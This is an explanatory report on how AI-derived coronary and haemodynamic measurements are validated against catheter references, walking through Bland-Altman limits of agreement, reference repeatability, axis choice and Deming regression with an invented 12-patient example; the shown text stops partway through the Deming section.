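# Validating AI-derived physiological measurements against invasive reference standards

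## AI measurements, invasive references and the question of agreement

Doctors measure some quantities inside the heart and its arteries by inserting a catheter (a thin tube) or a wire with a sensor on it. Software can now estimate several of these quantities from images and signals that hospitals already collect. To find out whether an estimate is good enough to use, researchers take both measurements in the same patients and compare them. They usually do this with methods from medical statistics, most of which are older than the software.

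Here, an AI measurement is a value that software computes from an image or signal. The invasive reference is a catheter or wire measurement. Calling it a reference means only that the AI measurement is compared with it. The true value remains unknown, which causes much of the difficulty in validation.

### What the catheters measure, and why people want to avoid them

The coronary arteries feed the heart muscle. In coronary angiography, a doctor threads a catheter to the mouth of these arteries, injects a contrast dye and films it with X-rays. The film shows narrowings in the large arteries, but it does not directly show how much blood flows through them or the condition of the tiny vessels downstream.

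Coronary flow reserve (CFR) is coronary blood flow under drug-induced maximal flow divided by flow at rest. A CFR of 3 means that flow can triple when the muscle needs it. In a patient with chest pain and no serious narrowing, a low value points to disease of the small vessels. Doctors commonly obtain it by thermodilution, that is, by injecting cold saline and timing the temperature change downstream. *Coronary Microvascular Dysfunction and Vasospastic Angina* describes the simpler "bolus" version. The doctor puts a wire with a temperature sensor into the artery and quickly injects 3 mL of room-temperature saline, and software works out the mean transit time, roughly how long the cool saline takes to reach the sensor. Three injections give an average at rest. The drug adenosine then opens up the vessels, and three more injections give an average at maximal flow. Faster flow means a shorter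 transit time, so:

CFR = transit time at rest ÷ transit time at maximal flow

Times of 0.9 and 0.3 seconds give a CFR of 3. With this method, doctors often treat a CFR below 2.5 as abnormal, though some studies use a cutoff of 2.0. In the newer "continuous" version, a pump infuses saline at a steady rate through a small extra catheter, and the temperature of the mixed blood and saline gives the flow in millilitres per minute.

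Fractional flow reserve (FFR) is the pressure beyond a narrowing in a large artery divided by the pressure before it, at maximal flow. A doctor measures it with a pressure-sensing wire. If the pressure is 100 mmHg before the narrowing and 75 mmHg beyond it, the FFR is 0.75. Cardiologists usually count an FFR of 0.80 or less as significant, which makes the narrowing a candidate for a stent.

Heart filling pressure is the pressure in the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, just before it contracts. A doctor can measure it directly with a catheter in the ventricle, or indirectly by lodging a balloon-tipped catheter in a branch of the lung artery and reading the "wedge" pressure there. Both methods require a catheter in or near the heart, even though doctors may want to follow the pressure over weeks.

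The case for replacing these measurements rests mostly on how few patients get them. Thakur, Roper and colleagues (2026), in *PUNCH*, put the number of coronary angiograms in Europe and the United States at about 4 million a year, and the number of patients who have a thermodilution test at a few thousand. FFR has far stronger trial evidence but is still uncommon. Doctors measure fewer than one in five intermediate narrowings invasively, according to Sarwar, Daniyal and colleagues (2026) in *Angiography-derived versus pressure-wire–based physiological assessment to guide percutaneous coronary intervention*. Hafez, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Fractional Flow Reserve Assessment*, blame the cost, added time, special equipment and use of adenosine, which can cause chest pain and breathlessness.

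The risk and time involved in invasive measurement are weaker reasons to replace it with software than one might expect. *Invasive Assessment of Coronary Microcirculation* cites a series of 467 continuous flow measurements in 100 patients, in which the catheter tore one artery badly enough to need repair. Sarwar and colleagues pooled three randomised trials and found that guiding treatment without the wire shortened the procedure by only 2.8 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values plausible given the data) of 0.7 to 4.9. Software could matter more by increasing the number of patients who get any measurement at all.

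### Learning from the wire, or starting from physics

Some AI measurements come from models that learn from invasive readings. Developers collect images from patients who were also measured with a pressure wire, and adjust a model until its output comes close to the wire's reading. *Artificial Intelligence-Derived Fractional Flow Reserve in Routine Clinical Practice* (Ben-Assa, Samuels and colleagues, 2026) describes one such commercial program, AutocathFFR. The program finds the outline of the vessel in ordinary angiograms from at least two angles, extracts more than 150 features from each frame, such as the length of the narrowing and the taper of the vessel, and passes them to a regression model that returns an FFR. Its developers trained it on more than 1,500 vessels with matching wire readings. It does not solve equations for blood flow. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically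 ill and surgical patients* (Michard, Mulder and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar models that estimate blood pressure from the light signal of a pulse oximeter. These models still need regular calibration, usually against an arm cuff.

Other AI measurements infer the quantity from physics, separately for each patient. PUNCH, a CFR program that Thakur and colleagues checked against bolus thermodilution in 20 patients, is one of these. It takes two angiograms, one at rest and one at maximal flow, and traces the left anterior descending artery (the vessel down the front of the heart) through the frames. It then stacks the brightness along the artery into a picture with distance on one axis and time on the other. Advancing dye makes a slanted edge in that picture, and the slope of the edge is roughly the speed of the blood. Neural networks fit the whole picture at once, under a penalty for departing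 from the film and another for breaking the equation that governs how dye travels:

∂I/∂t + u ∂I/∂s − D ∂²I/∂s² = 0

Here, I is the brightness at distance s and time t, u is the blood velocity and D describes how fast the dye spreads. The CFR is the average velocity at maximal flow divided by the average velocity at rest. The networks are trained from scratch for each patient, without any invasive readings.

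That independence has limits, because the part of PUNCH that finds the artery in the film learned from labelled images. The equation also treats the artery as a single line, and Thakur and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail where vessels overlap, twist sharply or branch. The ratio of velocities equals the ratio of flows only if the artery is the same width in both films. PUNCH removes the need for the wire, but the patient still has the angiogram and the adenosine.

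Hafez and colleagues describe a hybrid approach, in which a model for CT scans was trained on 12,000 computer-generated artery trees to reproduce the FFR that a flow simulation calculated for each.

In a validation study, a model trained to match wire readings will tend to agree with them on average, and it will reproduce any systematic error in them. It also needs testing on patients who were not in its training data. If a physics-based estimate is consistently higher or lower than the catheter reading, either the estimate or the catheter could be wrong.

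### Two bathroom scales

Suppose a family of four buys a new bathroom scale. On their old scale they weigh 20, 50, 65 and 90 kg, and on the new one they weigh 23, 53, 68 and 93 kg.

Association is the degree to which two measurements rise and fall together across people, and here it is perfect. Agreement is how close two measurements of the same quantity are in the same person, in the units of measurement. Here the new scale always reads 3 kg higher than the old one, so the bias, the average difference (new minus old), is +3 kg. Subtracting 3 kg from each new reading would correct this constant bias. If the new scale instead read 10% heavy, it would be 2 kg too high for the child and 9 kg too high for the heaviest adult. Subtracting one fixed number would not correct this proportional bias.

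Repeatability is how much one method varies when it measures the same person again under the same conditions, as when an adult steps off a scale and straight back on. If the old scale's readings vary by 4 kg between attempts, no new scale can match it closely. Bland and Altman (1986) made this point about medical instruments in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*. A scale can also give the same wrong weight every morning, so good repeatability does not guarantee accuracy. *A scoping review of statistical methods* reports that high repeatability can coexist with poor agreement.

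Bland and Altman were responding to medical researchers who kept reporting association as though it were agreement. Vallejos (2026) explains in *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* that correlation measures departure from any straight line, while agreement measures departure from the line on which both readings are equal.

A method with zero average bias can still be inaccurate in individual vessels. In the 504 vessels that Ben-Assa and colleagues analysed, AutocathFFR and the wire differed by 0.00 on average, but the standard deviation of the differences was 0.08. In a single vessel, the software could easily read 0.10 too high or too low, enough to change a result from 0.85 to 0.75 and cross the treatment threshold.

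### How far the reference can be trusted

Invasive CFR measurements vary when repeated. Gallinoro, Bertolone and colleagues, in *Reproducibility of bolus versus continuous thermodilution for assessment of coronary microvascular function*, measured 102 patients twice with each method. The two bolus readings of CFR differed by 31% on average, and the two continuous readings by 13%. Repeated FFR readings differed by about 2%.

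The differences between the paired bolus readings had a standard deviation of 1.36, in patients whose average CFR was about 3.3. If the two readings have independent errors of the same size, the error in a single reading has a standard deviation of 1.36 ÷ √2, or about 0.96. Even an AI measurement with no error would then differ from a single bolus reading by more than 1.9 (1.96 × 0.96) in either direction in one patient in 20. For continuous thermodilution, the same calculation gives about 0.6.

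The two versions of thermodilution also give different mean values for CFR. *Continuous vs Bolus Thermodilution to Assess Microvascular Resistance Reserve* (2023) reported a mean CFR of 3.47 by bolus and 2.67 by continuous infusion in 175 patients, with a correlation of only 0.28. Gallinoro and colleagues found that, with a cut-off of 2.5, the two methods classified 35% of patients differently. Software that reproduced the continuous reading exactly would therefore appear biased by −0.8 in a study that used bolus injections as its reference.

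FFR is a steadier reference. *How Do PET Myocardial Blood Flow Reserve and FFR Differ?* gives a standard deviation of 0.02 for the difference between readings a few minutes apart, with almost no bias. Hafez and colleagues point out that FFR still depends on where the wire sits, on drift in the pressure sensor and on whether the drug produced maximal flow. Near 0.80, a shift of 0.02 can change the decision. In *First-in-Human Experience With a Novel Monorail Microcatheter*, Candreva, Hada and colleagues (2026) repeated FFR and CFR measurements in 13 patients with a new catheter. Between the first reading and the second, one patient crossed the FFR threshold of 0.80 and three crossed a CFR threshold of 2.0. Thirteen patients are too few to establish either rate, but the lower rate for FFR is consistent with the larger studies.

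The problem is worst for filling pressure, because doctors use two different invasive readings interchangeably. *Poor Agreement between Pulmonary Capillary Wedge Pressure and Left Ventricular End-Diastolic Pressure* reports that wedge pressure averaged 2.87 mmHg below end-diastolic pressure in 101 patients. The two differed by more than 5 mmHg in 43% of patients and by more than 10 mmHg in 21%. An AI measurement could therefore agree closely with one reading and poorly with the other.

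### Twelve invented patients

Published comparisons rely on a few statistics that measure different things. Bland–Altman analysis estimates how far apart the two readings are likely to be in any one patient. Deming regression, a straight-line fit that allows for measurement error in both variables, shows whether the AI measurement runs high or low by a fixed amount or in proportion to the quantity being measured. Spearman correlation measures how similarly the two methods rank the same patients.

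This table uses invented values for 12 hypothetical patients to make the differences easier to see.

| Invented patient | Invasive CFR | AI CFR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 11 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| **Mean** | **2.7** | **2.4** |

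The AI measurement is on average 0.3 lower than the catheter measurement, a bias of −0.3, but the difference varies between patients. The two readings never differ by more than 0.4 in the first six patients, while patient 12 has 5.0 by catheter and 3.9 by software. Both methods still give patient 12 the highest value in the group.

With a cut-off of 2.5, the methods disagree about patients 6, 7 and 9. The software would classify patient 6 as normal and the other two as abnormal. Patients 6 and 7 lie within 0.1 of the cut-off by catheter, so a second catheter reading might well have put them on the other side of it. Patient 9 measured 3.2 by catheter and 2.3 by software. This looks like a software error, unless the catheter reading came from bolus thermodilution, where even two readings by the same catheter can differ by 0.9.

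## Bland-Altman analysis: bias and limits of agreement

In the 1970s, medical researchers usually compared two measurement methods by calculating a correlation coefficient. The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland thought this answered the wrong question. In *Assessing agreement between methods of measurement*, they recall presenting an alternative at a statistics conference in Cambridge in 1981 and publishing it in *The Statistician* in 1983. Their clinical colleagues found that paper inaccessible, so Altman and Bland wrote a plainer one for the *Lancet* in 1986, which became one of the most cited statistical papers ever published. *Tree models for covariate-dependent method agreement with repeated measurements in clinical research* (Karapetyan, Zeileis and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which 85% of method comparison studies used Bland-Altman analysis.

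The idea is to subtract one reading from the other in each patient and then describe the differences.

### The case against correlation

The usual correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely the points on a graph follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Bland and Altman wrote in the *Lancet* paper that r is not an indicator of agreement. For the 12 invented patients, r is 0.92, which many readers would mistake for a sign that the software agrees well with the catheter.

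Readings can rise and fall together without matching, as with the bathroom scales. If the software doubled all its readings, r would still be 0.92.

The coefficient also depends on how much the patients' CFR varies. Among the six invented patients in the middle of the range (patients 4 to 9), r drops to 0.51 because their CFR values are more alike. The software is no worse in these patients, and the standard deviation of the differences is slightly smaller (0.43 instead of 0.47). A study that recruits people with very low and very high CFR will therefore get a high r almost automatically.

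A small p-value does not show agreement either. It is evidence that the two methods are related, as we would expect of methods designed to measure the same quantity.

Bland and Altman gave real examples of measurements that correlated strongly but agreed poorly. In one comparison of two ways to estimate gestational age, r was 0.85, yet babies at 35 weeks by one method ranged from 34 to 39.5 weeks by the other. For their demonstration, Bland measured how fast 17 colleagues and relatives could exhale, using a large meter and a small one. The correlation was 0.94, but one person scored 178 litres per minute on the large meter and 259 on the small one.

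### The calculation

Here are the invented patients again, with the average of each pair of readings and the difference (AI measurement minus invasive reference).

| Invented patient | Invasive CFR | AI CFR | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.30 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.40 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.90 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.80 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.15 | −0.1 |
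| 6 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.55 | +0.3 |
| 7 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.25 | −0.7 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.75 | −0.3 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.75 | −0.9 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.65 | +0.1 |
| 11 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.65 | −0.7 |
| 12 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 4.45 | −1.1 |

The differences add up to −3.6, so the bias is −3.6 ÷ 12 = −0.30.

To get the standard deviation, subtract the bias from each difference, square the results and add them up, which gives 2.40. Then divide by one less than the number of patients and take the square root:

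standard deviation = √(2.40 ÷ 11) = 0.467

If the differences follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of their mean. The limits of agreement mark that range:

−0.30 − 1.96 × 0.467 = −1.22

−0.30 + 1.96 × 0.467 = 0.62

In about 95% of similar patients, the AI measurement should lie between 1.22 below the catheter reading and 0.62 above it. These limits are imprecise because they come from only twelve patients, and another twelve would give different ones.

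Adding 0.30 to every AI measurement would remove the bias and move the limits to −0.92 and 0.92, without changing the distance between them. In the example, the two methods would then classify two patients differently at a cut-off of 2.5, instead of three. The correction comes from the same 12 patients, so it may work less well in others.

Researchers usually show the results in a Bland-Altman plot. Each point represents one patient, with the difference between the two readings on the vertical axis and their average on the horizontal axis. Three horizontal lines mark the bias and the two limits of agreement. Altman and Bland regarded the plot as a way to check the assumptions behind the numbers, not as the method itself.

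### How much disagreement is too much

The limits of agreement describe how far apart the two methods are. Whether that difference is acceptable depends on how doctors will use the measurement. In the example, an AI measurement of 2.5 could correspond to a catheter reading anywhere from about 1.9 to 3.7. Someone deciding which patients to send for a catheter test might tolerate that range, but the measurement would be a poor basis for telling a patient that their small vessels are healthy.

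Bland and Altman advised researchers to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, because this helps them interpret the result and choose the number of patients. Researchers may also be tempted to choose a generous margin after seeing the limits. For the two meters, Bland and Altman thought that differences of 10 litres per minute would not affect treatment, while differences of 100 probably would. The limits were about −80 and +76, which they called unacceptable. By contrast, they found a pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen through the skin, acceptable for clinical use. Its bias of 0.42 percentage points was clearly different from zero, but the limits of −2.0 and 2.8 were narrow enough.

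Some published standards set margins for particular instruments. For CFR, the catheter's error also restricts how narrow a sensible margin can be. Even perfect software would have limits of agreement of about ±1.9 against a single bolus reading, so no software could meet a margin of ±1.0 in such a study except by luck. The invented patients, with a standard deviation of 0.467, make agreement look better than it would be in such a study.

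The limits of agreement are calculated from the data, so they widen as the disagreement grows and will always contain most of the points. All 12 invented patients lie between them, but it is a common mistake to conclude from this that the two methods are equivalent. Silveira, Vieira and Siqueira (2023), in *Accuracy, precision, and agreement statistical tests*, attribute this mistake to the lack of a formal decision rule. They propose three statistical tests, for equal averages, equal precision and a match to the line on which both readings are equal.

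Silveira and colleagues' own results support keeping the clinical judgement. All three tests found no significant difference between the two meters in the 17 people, and they called the meters strictly equivalent, yet the meters can differ by nearly 80 litres per minute in one person. A test can easily miss a difference in such a small group, and two methods can match on average and in precision while both are too imprecise to replace each other.

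### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the differences are roughly normal. The CFR readings themselves often won't be, but they don't need to be, because subtracting one reading from the other removes most of the variation between patients. A histogram of the differences is the usual check. In the example, the differences range from −1.1 to 0.3, so the upper limit of 0.62 is about twice the largest positive difference. This could mean that the distribution is skewed, though it is hard to tell from 12 values. A few extreme values can also shift the bias and inflate the standard deviation. Vallejos suggests replacing the mean and standard deviation with versions that resist outliers.

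A more serious assumption is that the bias and the spread are the same for low and high readings. In the example, a straight line through the Bland-Altman plot slopes downwards, and the difference falls by about 0.25 for each unit of the average. The 95% confidence interval for this slope runs from −0.54 to 0.04, so chance could explain it. If the trend is real, a single pair of limits is wrong at both ends. One remedy is to let the limits follow the line:

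expected difference = 0.35 − 0.25 × average

The standard deviation around the line is 0.42. The limits of agreement are therefore −0.85 and 0.78 at an average CFR of 1.5. At an average of 4.0, they are −1.49 and 0.15, so nearly all of the errors are negative.

Sometimes the differences grow in proportion to the measurement, as they would with a scale that reads 10% heavy. Bland and Altman recommend taking the logarithm of every reading before calculating the limits. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of the ratio of the original readings, so taking antilogs of the limits gives limits for that ratio. In their heart ultrasound example, one way of measuring how fast the heart muscle shortens gave between 0.80 and 1.27 times the result of the other for about 95% of patients.

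For the invented patients, the log method gives an average ratio of 0.90 with limits of 0.65 and 1.26. Percentage differences, one of the variants in the software that Chatfield, Cole and colleagues describe in *blandaltman*, give nearly the same bias, −10%. Neither version quite fits these data, and sloping limits suit them better. Taking logs weakens the correlation between difference and average from −0.52 to −0.32, so some trend remains. The ratio limits also allow an AI measurement of 5.1 when the catheter gives 4.0, although no patient with a catheter reading above 2.4 had an AI measurement more than 0.1 too high.

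Silveira and colleagues revisit two examples in which Bland and Altman dealt with a bias that changed with the size of the measurement. For two ways of estimating plasma volume in 99 people, multiplying one set of values by 1.11 worked better than taking logs. In 45 samples of human milk, one fat test overestimated low values and underestimated high ones, so Bland and Altman drew sloping limits of agreement. A trained model that shrinks its estimates towards the average produces the same pattern of error.

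### Angiography-derived FFR

Taylor, Saxton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking the Bland-Altman plot when quantifying virtual coronary physiology* that the standard limits of agreement are misleading for fractional flow reserve (FFR) estimated from angiograms, because agreement worsens as the arterial narrowing becomes more severe.

This is partly because FFR is a ratio that normally cannot exceed 1. If the software and wire readings average 0.95, they can differ by at most 0.10 (0.90 and 1.00). At an average of 0.70, they can differ by much more. Severe narrowings are also more complex and harder to model. One pair of limits for the whole range is therefore too wide for healthy vessels and too narrow for diseased ones. A study that includes many healthy vessels will make the software look more accurate than it would be in practice.

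Their solution uses quantile regression. Ordinary regression fits a line through the average of the points, while quantile regression fits a line that leaves a chosen share of the points below it. A line with half of the points below it gives the median difference. Lines with 2.5% and 97.5% of the points below them serve as the limits. These limits can widen or narrow along the plot, and the method doesn't assume that the differences are normally distributed. Taylor and colleagues applied both methods to data from a validation study by their own group.

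| Method | Average of software and wire FFR | Typical difference | 95% limits | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Whole range | −0.01 (mean) | −0.28 to 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Quantile regression | 0.90 | −0.01 (median) | −0.09 to 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Quantile regression | 0.80 | +0.03 (median) | −0.20 to 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Quantile regression | 0.70 | +0.07 (median) | −0.31 to 0.37 | 0.68 |

The limits of agreement at 0.70 are almost four times as wide as those at 0.90. Taylor and colleagues recommend that studies report the result at the treatment threshold of 0.80. Even at that threshold, the software and the wire could differ by 0.20, enough for the software to classify a clearly significant narrowing as clearly harmless.

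The method needs a lot of data. In a study of 100 vessels, only two or three lie beyond each limit, and those few determine where the outer lines go. In a study of 12 patients, the expected number beyond each limit is only 0.3. Taylor and colleagues do not give the number of vessels behind these figures or any confidence intervals for the limits. The general widening is convincing and has a clear explanation, but the exact width at 0.70 is less certain.

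Agreement can also worsen at high values. Karapetyan and colleagues compared a finger-cuff estimate of cardiac output, the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute, with a catheter measurement in 51 patients who had heart surgery. They used an algorithm that splits patients into groups wherever the bias or spread changes. It could split on variables including age, sex, weight and existing illnesses, but it split only on cardiac output itself, with better agreement at or below about 6.5 litres per minute.

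### Several readings or vessels per patient

The basic method assumes one pair of readings from each patient. Many studies take several and average them, which reduces random error and narrows the limits of agreement. These limits understate the disagreement to expect if doctors use single readings.

Bland and Altman gave a correction for two readings by each method:

corrected standard deviation = √(s_D² + ¼s₁² + ¼s₂²)

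s_D is the standard deviation of the differences between the two methods' averages, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the differences between each method's repeated readings. For the two meters, s_D was 33.2, and the correction raised it to 37.7, close to the 38.8 found from single readings.

If each catheter value in the example were the average of two continuous thermodilution readings, each with an error of about 0.3, the limits for a single reading would be −1.31 and 0.71 instead of −1.22 and 0.62.

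This correction works if the true value stays the same between readings. When it changes, as cardiac output can from minute to minute, Karapetyan and colleagues keep each pair of simultaneous readings together. They calculate how much the differences vary within and between patients, and combine the two.

Vessels from one patient share the same image quality and often the same anatomy, so ten vessels from one person carry less information than one vessel from each of ten people. *Open-Source Framework for the Visualization, Quantification, and Analysis of 4D Flow* (Lasso, Iacovella and colleagues, 2026) used 108 MRI measurements of blood flow from only 13 patients and adjusted the analysis for this. The new software agreed closely with a commercial program, with a bias of −0.1 mL per heartbeat and limits of agreement of −2.3 and 2.2 mL. Both programs gave values about 2 mL lower on average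 than a different MRI technique, and typically differed from it by more than 20%. Two programs that analyse the same images can therefore agree closely without either being accurate.

### Which value goes on the horizontal axis

Many researchers prefer to plot the differences against the invasive reference alone because they trust it more than the software. Statisticians have debated this choice for decades because it can create or hide a proportional bias.

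Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, said that plotting against the reference is misleading. Their reasoning is easiest to follow with one patient. Suppose that the catheter happens to read too high. The point moves to the right, because the catheter reading is on the horizontal axis. It also moves down, because the difference is the AI measurement minus the catheter reading. Readings that are too low move points to the left and up. The result is a downward slope even when the software has no proportional bias. If the two methods vary equally across patients and have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between the difference and the reference is:

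−√((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

They demonstrated this with 200 blood pressure measurements by finger and by arm cuff. The two methods had a correlation of 0.83, so the formula predicts a correlation of −0.29 between the difference (finger minus arm) and the arm reading when there is no real trend. The actual correlation was −0.14. The difference had a correlation of +0.44 with the finger reading and 0.17 with the average of the two, so the same data suggested a downward trend when plotted against the arm reading and an upward trend when plotted against the finger reading. For the invented patients, the correlations are −0.67 against the catheter, −0.31 against the software and −0.52 against the average.

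Krouwer (2008), in *Why Bland-Altman plots should use X, not (Y+X)/2*, argued that when one method is a reference, the horizontal axis should show the reference value instead of the mean of the two methods. According to a summary by the statistics software company Analyse-it, the reasoning is that the axis should show the best estimate of the true value, which the reference provides. *The Bland-Altman method should not be used when one of the two* goes further, recommending that researchers abandon the Bland-Altman method when the reference has almost no error and regress the differences on the reference instead. *Infrared Thermography for Measuring Elevated Body Temperature*, a study of thermal cameras, plotted the differences against both the reference and the mean. The trends in the two plots differed, and neither plot was clearly better.

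The answer depends largely on how noisy the two methods are. Taffé (2018), in *Effective plots to assess bias and precision in method comparison studies*, worked out the slope to expect when differences are plotted against the average. If there is no proportional bias, it simplifies to:

slope = 2(σ²_AI − σ²_ref) ÷ (4σ²_true + σ²_AI + σ²_ref)

Here, σ²_AI and σ²_ref are the variances of the two methods' errors, and σ²_true is the variance of the true values across patients. If one method is noisier than the other, the plot slopes even if neither is biased.

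The table below applies this to three comparisons. It uses the error sizes reported for each catheter method and assumed standard deviations for the true values of 0.10 for FFR and 1.0 for CFR. For FFR, the software's random error is based on the standard deviation of 0.08 that Ben-Assa and colleagues found. For CFR, the software is hypothetical and has no error.

| Comparison, with no real proportional bias | Slope against the average | Slope against the reference |
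|---|---|---|
| FFR software and pressure wire | +0.26 | −0.02 |
| Perfect CFR software and continuous thermodilution | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Perfect CFR software and bolus thermodilution | −0.37 | −0.48 |

For FFR, Krouwer's advice to plot differences against the reference is better. The pressure wire is so repeatable that this creates almost no false trend, while plotting against the average creates a sizeable one. For bolus CFR, both plots make perfect software appear to underestimate high values, and plotting against the average is only slightly less misleading.

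Catheter noise cannot explain all of the slope of −0.25 in the invented patients. Their differences have a standard deviation of 0.467, and even if all of that variation came from the catheter, the slope would be only about −0.10. The rest would have to come from a real proportional bias or from chance.

### Software trained on the reference

Hopkins (2004), in *Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses*, criticised the average plot for a different reason. He simulated a manufacturer who measures people with a new instrument and a trusted reference method, then calibrates the instrument with an equation that predicts the reference reading from the instrument's. When he tested the calibrated instrument on 400 new simulated people, a regression of the reference on the instrument showed no bias, but the Bland-Altman plot showed a clear trend. He concluded that researchers should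 abandon the plot in favour of regression.

Any model that learns from invasive readings, as AutocathFFR does, is in a similar position to Hopkins's instrument, because its predictions vary less than the readings they predict. Cesana and Antonelli (2023), in *Bland and Altman agreement method*, calculated from Hopkins's settings that the reference readings have a variance of 178 and the instrument's readings 134. The expected slope of the difference (instrument minus reference) against the average of the two readings is −0.15. From the same figures, the slope is zero against the instrument's reading and −0.25 against the reference.

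Cesana and Antonelli object that Hopkins fitted the calibration line by ordinary least squares, which ignores error in the instrument, instead of Deming regression. This is a fair criticism of how his hypothetical manufacturer calibrated the instrument, but it does not help someone who has to test existing software that was trained in a similar way.

Hopkins's instrument has an average reading of 50. When it reads 70, the reference method also gives 70 on average, so it is unbiased for a doctor who has only the instrument's reading. But people who measure 70 by the reference method get an average of 65 from the instrument, which is a second kind of bias. This bias matters when checking whether FFR software misses severe disease, and a regression of wire measurements on software measurements would not reveal it.

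Batterham (2004), in *Commentary on Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses*, largely accepted Hopkins's argument as it applies to comparisons with an established reference. He pointed out that the false trend disappears when patients vary widely compared with the errors, and he did not call the Bland-Altman plot redundant. He also doubted that Bland and Altman would object to regression for these comparisons. Bland and Altman (2003), in *Applying the Right Statistics*, describe a regression technique alongside the limits of agreement.

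Hopkins also gave an example without calibration, in which two unbiased methods have errors of 1 and 2 units and the true values have a standard deviation of 5. The Bland-Altman plot also slopes in this example, but by Taffé's formula the slope is only about 0.06. Bland and Altman had already accepted in 1995 that unequal errors could cause a trend, but said it would be noticeable only if one method was considerably noisier than the other, as may well be the case with bolus thermodilution.

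Taffé showed that the opposite mistake is also possible. In his simulation, the new method read 1.2 times the true value minus 4 units, and the reference was noisier than the new method. The effects of the proportional bias and the reference's extra noise cancelled out, so the Bland-Altman plot looked flat. After he corrected the new method to remove its bias, a trend appeared.

His solution is to measure each person several times with the reference method, estimate the true value from those readings, and plot both methods against the estimate. In a simulation of 100 people, this method estimated the bias well, giving a proportional factor of 1.19 when the true one was 1.20. But each person had 10 to 15 reference readings, which is feasible with a blood pressure cuff but hardly with a wire in a coronary artery. Two readings per patient, as Gallinoro and colleagues took, are more realistic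 and are enough to estimate how noisy the catheter is.

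## Deming regression: fitting a line when both measurements have error

Random error in the reference tilts a Bland-Altman plot and also distorts the regression line of the AI measurement on the reference. These are the same problem, because the slope of the differences against the reference always equals the slope of that line minus 1. For the 12 invented patients, the line has a slope of 0.72, so the differences fall by 0.28 for each unit increase in the catheter reading.

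Deming regression can remove the distortion, but researchers need to know how the errors of the two methods compare in size.

### Why the ordinary line is too flat

Ordinary least squares picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances from the points. The calculation needs three sums, taken over each patient's distance from the two means (2.7 for the catheter, 2.4 for the software):

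- S_ref, the squared catheter distances: 13.42
- S_AI, the squared AI distances: 8.24
- S_both, the products of the two distances: 9.63

The ordinary slope is S_both ÷ S_ref = 9.63 ÷ 13.42 = 0.72.

This method treats every catheter reading as exact. Errors in those readings spread the points sideways, so the cloud gets wider without getting any taller and the line through it gets flatter. Fontanari and Santos (2026), in *The Same Problem by Different Names*, give the size of the effect:

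expected slope = true slope × σ²_true ÷ (σ²_true + σ²_ref)

Here σ²_true is the variance of the true values across patients and σ²_ref is the variance of the reference's errors. With the spread of CFR assumed earlier, error-free software would have an expected slope of 0.52 against bolus thermodilution, which corresponds to the false trend of −0.48 in the Bland-Altman plot.

Recruiting more patients doesn't correct the flattened slope. Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, points out that the flattening depends only on how the error in the horizontal variable compares with the spread of true values. A study of 10,000 patients would give a very precise estimate of the wrong slope, 0.52. Random error in the vertical variable, here the software's measurement, makes the slope less certain but does not bias it.

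Researchers can mistake this flattening for a real difference between methods. *Statistical Conclusion Validity* re-examines a psychology experiment that measured how well people detected a signal in each of two time intervals. The experimenters regressed one set of scores on the other, found a slope of 0.908 (95% confidence interval 0.844 to 0.973), and concluded that the two sets differed. A reanalysis that allowed for error in both sets gave a slope of 0.963, which is not significantly different from 1.

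### The Deming line

Deming regression starts from a model of how the two readings arise:

reference = true value + reference error

AI measurement = intercept + slope × true value + AI error

The errors are independent of each other and of the true value, and each has a constant variance. The error-variance ratio, δ, is the variance of the AI measurement's errors divided by the variance of the reference's errors. The method then estimates the line and every patient's true value together, by minimising the sum over patients of

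(reference − true value)² + (AI measurement − point on the line)² ÷ δ

A large δ means that the software is the noisier method, so the fit tolerates larger vertical misses. If δ is 1, the method minimises the perpendicular distances from the points to the line. The slope has an exact formula:

slope = [S_AI − δS_ref + √((S_AI − δS_ref)² + 4δS_both²)] ÷ (2S_both)

The line always passes through the two means, so the intercept is the mean AI measurement minus the slope times the mean reference. For the invented patients at δ = 1:

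slope = [8.24 − 13.42 + √((−5.18)² + 4 × 9.63²)] ÷ 19.26 = 0.77

intercept = 2.4 − 0.77 × 2.7 = 0.33 (before rounding the slope)

R. J. Adcock worked out how to fit the line for equal errors in 1878, and C. H. Kummell extended the method to any error ratio in 1879. It got little attention until Tjalling Koopmans revived it in 1936. A 1943 book by the statistician W. Edwards Deming then made it popular, especially among clinical chemists, who routinely compare laboratory tests. Cornbleet and Gochman (1979), in *Incorrect least-squares regression coefficients in method-comparison analysis*, tested three methods of recovering a known slope from imprecise readings and found Deming's the most useful. In the 1990s Kristian Linnet developed a weighted version and studied the effect of assuming the wrong δ.

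The next table shows how far the answer depends on δ in the example.

| Assumed δ | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all the error is in the catheter) | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
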